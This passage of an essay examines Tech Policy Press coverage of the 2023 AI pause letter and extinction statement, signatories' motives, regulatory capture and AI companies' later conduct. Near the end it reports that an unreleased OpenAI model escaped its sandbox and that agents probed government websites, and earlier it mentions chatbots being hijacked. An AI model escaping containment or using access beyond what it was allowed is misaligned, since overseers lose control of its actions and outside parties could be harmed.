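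Governments began to take existential risk more seriously in 2023. The Center for AI Safety recalled in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier. By June, the Biden administration had a research plan that called for more work on the "existential risk" of artificial general intelligence. But the critics also needed to show that present harms had received less attention as a result.

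Events in the United States later that year mostly contradict them. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, praised the order as comprehensive, though she had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical harms could divert money and legislative attention from existing ones. Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

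Britain is a better example for the critics. At the AI Safety Summit the government hosted in November, three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise present harms, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. That is a reasonable way to plan an international meeting, since extinction would affect every country at once, but the most prominent gathering on AI that year still gave less time to present harms.

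Funding for AI ethics research also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a grant of $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Foundations take months to arrange a grant, so these two may have been under way before the spring. Still, they make it unlikely that the extinction statement caused an immediate collapse in funding.

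None of this can settle what legislators would have done without the statement. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing quickly after ChatGPT's release, and present harms might have received even more attention without competition from extinction risk. To find out, someone would have to compare what particular committees and agencies spent their time on before and after the spring of 2023, and work out what they had set aside. Burrell's claim about drowning out could still be true of institutions, but she offered no such evidence, and the signs from 2023 are more against it than for it.

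### Later essays

Tech Policy Press kept publishing critics of AI hype in the following years. Bender's *Media* page lists three essays that she co-wrote for the outlet. She wrote *"AI" Hurts Consumers and Workers — and Isn't Intelligent* (August 2023) and *The Myth of AGI* (June 2025) with Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, and *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (January 2026) with Nanna Inie.

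The titles alone suggest that the editors stayed interested in this line of criticism after the two statements were no longer news. The first emphasizes consumers and workers, as much of the 2023 criticism did, and the latest still has "AI" in quotation marks, though the systems had become far more capable by then. But a list of one contributor's work doesn't show how much space the outlet gave to people who disagreed with her.

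## How did the outlet read the signatories' motives, and was it right?

Tech Policy Press never settled on one account of why people signed the two statements. In his March article, Hendrix listed some financial and institutional connections and left readers to interpret them. The critics he quoted discussed who would gain. In a podcast that July, about AI hype in general, he compared enthusiasm for AI to religious faith. Outside contributors came closer to an accusation: Merchant thought fear helped OpenAI sell its products, and Burrell suspected that Altman had signed with European regulation in mind. Such suspicion is reasonable for a few executives but fits poorly with what is known about the scientists.

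### Musk's money and the Partnership on AI

Hendrix introduced the Future of Life Institute as "funded and advised by Elon Musk". He also reported that, according to its website, the institute had a relationship with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of universities and companies that promotes responsible use of AI. OpenAI was a partner in the coalition. Hendrix drew no conclusion from either connection.

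The two connections would in any case suggest opposite motives. Musk stood to gain if OpenAI slowed down, and he later started a competing company, xAI. OpenAI stood to lose, since the letter set the company's newest model as the limit. It therefore seems unlikely that the institute was doing OpenAI a favour through the Partnership on AI. OpenAI's leaders did not sign the letter.

The connection to Musk deserves more serious attention. Reuters at first called the Musk Foundation the primary donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then corrected this to "a major" donor. Margaret Mitchell told the agency that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI". Tegmark, FLI's president, found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition. He said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company". His account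 of the drafting agrees with FLI's FAQs.

Both accounts come from the organisation under suspicion, and a donor can influence an organisation without drafting anything. But Musk was worried about AI before he was OpenAI's rival. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, to persuade him to tone down his concerns. Rivalry may have made the pause more attractive to Musk in 2023, but it can't have been the source of his fear.

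Shiri Dori-Hacohen criticized Musk for a different reason, telling Reuters it was "pretty rich" for him to sign a warning about propaganda and untruth after misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter under his ownership. That is a fair reason to discount his signature, but it has no bearing on the others.

### Who gains from the warnings

Hendrix quoted Bender and Narayanan, who made claims about the letter's effects. Bender said that the letter's hype helped the people building AI to sell it. Narayanan suspected that the letter would "benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate, and not society". Neither said in those remarks that the signatories wanted this to happen.

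The fact that a statement benefits its signatories doesn't prove that they signed it for that reason. A doctor who recommends a vaccine increases the manufacturer's sales, but most doctors would recommend it anyway. To show that the signatories were insincere, a critic would need more evidence, such as private remarks that contradicted the public ones, or a signatory who changed position whenever his financial interest changed.

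Bender's own later work, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), provides a good example. It argues that the field's name was a marketing term from the start. According to her, John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal because he and his co-authors needed a label that would tie together diverse problems, appeal to a funding agency and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Even if she is right, McCarthy spent the rest of his career on the subject, so he could market the idea and believe in it at once.

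In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on the same day as Hendrix's article, Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) explained how the companies might benefit. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety were among AI's main risks, but thought the letter described a speculative version of each. They worried less about propaganda campaigns than about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to shift power from workers to companies, as when developers of image generators used artists' work without paying them. On security, they worried that attackers could hijack chatbots that people had connected to other software.

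They suggested two ways the companies could benefit from the letter. Talk of malicious propaganda gave developers a justification for keeping their models secret, which OpenAI had already used with GPT-4. They also called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats the sales pitch, because it exaggerated what the models could do and so made their developers look like "creators of otherworldly tools".

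The argument about secrecy is plausible but incomplete. The letter also asked for outside audits and government tracking of powerful systems, which a secretive company would hardly welcome. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that containment was hopeless because a language model based on Meta's LLaMA already ran on a 2020 laptop. Such a model did run on a laptop, but the pause did not cover models that small. The charge of criti-hype holds only if the letter exaggerated. They objected to its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", but later developments have supported that claim much more than their objection.

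Narayanan's position has moved since the 2023 essay, which criticized "fever dreams about AGI". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research nonprofit called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

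Some of his older views remain. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They do not want to rely mainly on slowing the technology down, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had produced, but Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

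They now discuss the belief in all-powerful superintelligence as a worldview that many AI chief executives share with some of the industry's strongest critics. The belief is hard to explain as a sales pitch when critics of the industry hold it too.

### What the signatories said

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked people why they had signed the pause letter. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions, some through written questionnaires, and spoke to 21 people in person. They wrote the paper, *Why They're Worried*, for a course that spring, and it had no peer review.

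Almost none of the participants signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the letter's apocalyptic scenarios. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

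The signatories wanted to get somebody's attention, and some had the developers in mind. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since none of them could easily slow down alone. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had regulators in mind, because he believed they would make the difference that a thousand signatures could not. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders admitted that AI was "too important to leave it to the free market".

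Their worries, which included misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, fraud, unemployment and the concentration of wealth, were mostly close to those of the AI ethics researchers. Phillip Isola of MIT, a former visiting scientist at OpenAI, was most worried about weapons. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried mainly about existential risk. He argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI. No signatory thought the market could be fully trusted with AI.

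These people do not seem like salesmen for the industry. Yet the interviews lend some support to what Bender and Narayanan said about effects. Vardi signed a text he mostly rejected, and a newspaper reader who saw his signature could not have known that. His real concern was the "clear and present danger", but his signature also added weight to the sentences about nonhuman minds.

The study has serious limits, and Struckman and Kupiec concede its "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed. Most of the interviews took place about a month after the letter came out, when it had already drawn a great deal of criticism, and some participants may have played down their agreement with it. Participants also approved how the paper represented them, and few people would tell a student that they had signed for money. Those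 named in the paper include neither Musk nor the head of any leading AI company, so the results don't show what motivated the people critics most distrusted.

The interviews also came before the extinction statement, many of whose signatories were academics with no AI product to sell. Academics have other interests, including research grants, and a professor may be more comfortable warning about future machines than about present harms that his own work contributes to. But that would be a different failing from helping OpenAI find customers.

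### AI as an article of faith

In *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Bender and Hanna about their podcast, where they mock exaggerated claims about AI. The interview appeared on 2 July, a month after the extinction statement, but nobody mentioned that statement or the pause letter. It is evidence of how Hendrix saw the industry, but it can't be treated as his reply to the signatories.

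Bender had brought a social media post that added "AI" to Einstein's equation E = mc². Hendrix suggested that such claims had become "articles of faith", in which AI would lead people to the Promised Land and doubters stood in the way of progress. Bender agreed, saying that doubters were treated as heretics and that she had heard people were calling her and Gebru "capability deniers". Hanna added an economic explanation, borrowing a term from the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser to describe the faith as an ideology that rested on the wealth going into AI and supported it. She contrasted a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI would be worth $4.4 trillion with the roughly $44 billion that, by her figures, had gone into AI deals over five years.

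All this was about people who expected AI to solve the world's problems. The signatories of the two statements were warning that it might do the opposite, although many of them shared the optimists' belief in its power. Hanna's account also doesn't require anyone to have lied. If the belief is a faith, the people who hold it are sincere, even if it is convenient for their investors. An ideology that attracts money may also be correct about the technology, so its claims have to be judged on other grounds.

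Hendrix was gloomier two years later. In *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), another interview with Bender and Hanna, he said people seemed to be making a "suicide pact with some mythical artificial intelligence". Either it would arrive and solve everything, or they would burn the world's resources and make the climate worse. He said this got him down the most. "Mythical" looks like the wrong word in 2026, but his worry about energy doesn't depend on it. He was criticising the people who wanted to build AI as fast as possible, so the criticism hardly applies to those who had asked for a pause.

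### The case for regulatory capture, and against it

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. In 2023 critics suspected the leading AI companies of attempting it, and the suspicion had some basis. A large company can afford licences and safety tests that can ruin a small one, so a company that is already ahead may welcome such requirements. The Future of Life Institute itself pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had called for regulation. These chief executives then signed a statement that imposed no obligation on them. It concerned future disasters, while many of the complaints against their companies were about existing products.

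Most of the largest technology companies, however, played the danger down, which would be surprising if talk of extinction served the industry as a whole. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Zuckerberg had said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called that fear overhyped in 2018, and in late 2023 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. There were exceptions, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the extinction statement. But by Metz's account, Zuckerberg was trying in 2014 to keep lawmakers from thinking that companies like his would harm the world. He expected frightening talk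 to bring regulation, which he didn't want.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide scheme. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which was much smaller than Microsoft or Meta and might have gained from rules they disliked. But in 2024 OpenAI joined Google and Meta in opposing a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed binding safety rules on developers of the most powerful models. A company that wanted regulation to shut out its competitors should have been pleased with the bill. A critic can reply that OpenAI wanted only rules it had shaped itself, which may be true, but then almost any position the company took would fit the theory. OpenAI's opposition is also a good reason to doubt that it was eager for regulation, though it doesn't show whether Altman was afraid of AI.

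Sam Altman's record is mixed evidence on whether his warnings were a sales pitch. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By late 2023, a few months after signing the extinction statement, he was telling an interviewer that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He had therefore softened his warning after OpenAI had a very successful product, which is roughly the opposite of what a sales pitch would require. But fear would also have been of some use in 2015 to a founder who wanted money and staff for a laboratory devoted to safe AI.

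### What the companies did later

In 2026 OpenAI did some of what the pause letter had asked for. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that it paused again in September because its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates that pause from 20 September to 1 October. Meanwhile the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that Altman had also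 joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.

Delays like these cost money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a signature, but they are not conclusive. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that when Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Employees had resigned, and warnings from former researchers had spread widely. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The September pause lasted 11 days, much less than the six months the 2023 letter called for.

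Altman's conduct in 2026 also can't prove what he believed in May 2023, because he has seen OpenAI's agents misbehave since then. But it fits the Future of Life Institute's guess, in its FAQs, that the companies "would like a pause" but felt pressure from competitors to keep going. Altman wanted his rivals to stop too.

Anthropic has faced harsher criticism, partly from people who organised or signed the 2023 warnings. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", using "safety branding" to court investors, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety says it joined the coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #86* that the Center led the effort, which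 had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They included Tegmark, Marcus and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, whom Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identified with the movement to accelerate AI development.

The episode is most informative about the organisers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, near the top of the signatories to its statement. Three years later it attacked his company the day before its shares went on sale. A front for the AI companies would have had no reason to do that.

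It is less informative about Anthropic's sincerity, because an accusation is not proof, however many people sign it. A company that warns about a technology and races to build it may be cynical, or its leaders may think that somebody will build it anyway and that they would be more careful than others. The organisers' firmer evidence, which Constantin reported, is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This retreat makes the company's promises less reliable, but people do abandon hard-to-keep promises about dangers they still believe in.

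The share sale gives some support to Bender's point about effects. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, nearly twice what Hanna thought had gone into AI deals in the five years before their interview. Years of warnings from the company's own leaders had not scared investors away. It is harder to tell whether the warnings attracted any of that money, because by then investors also had far more capable products to judge.
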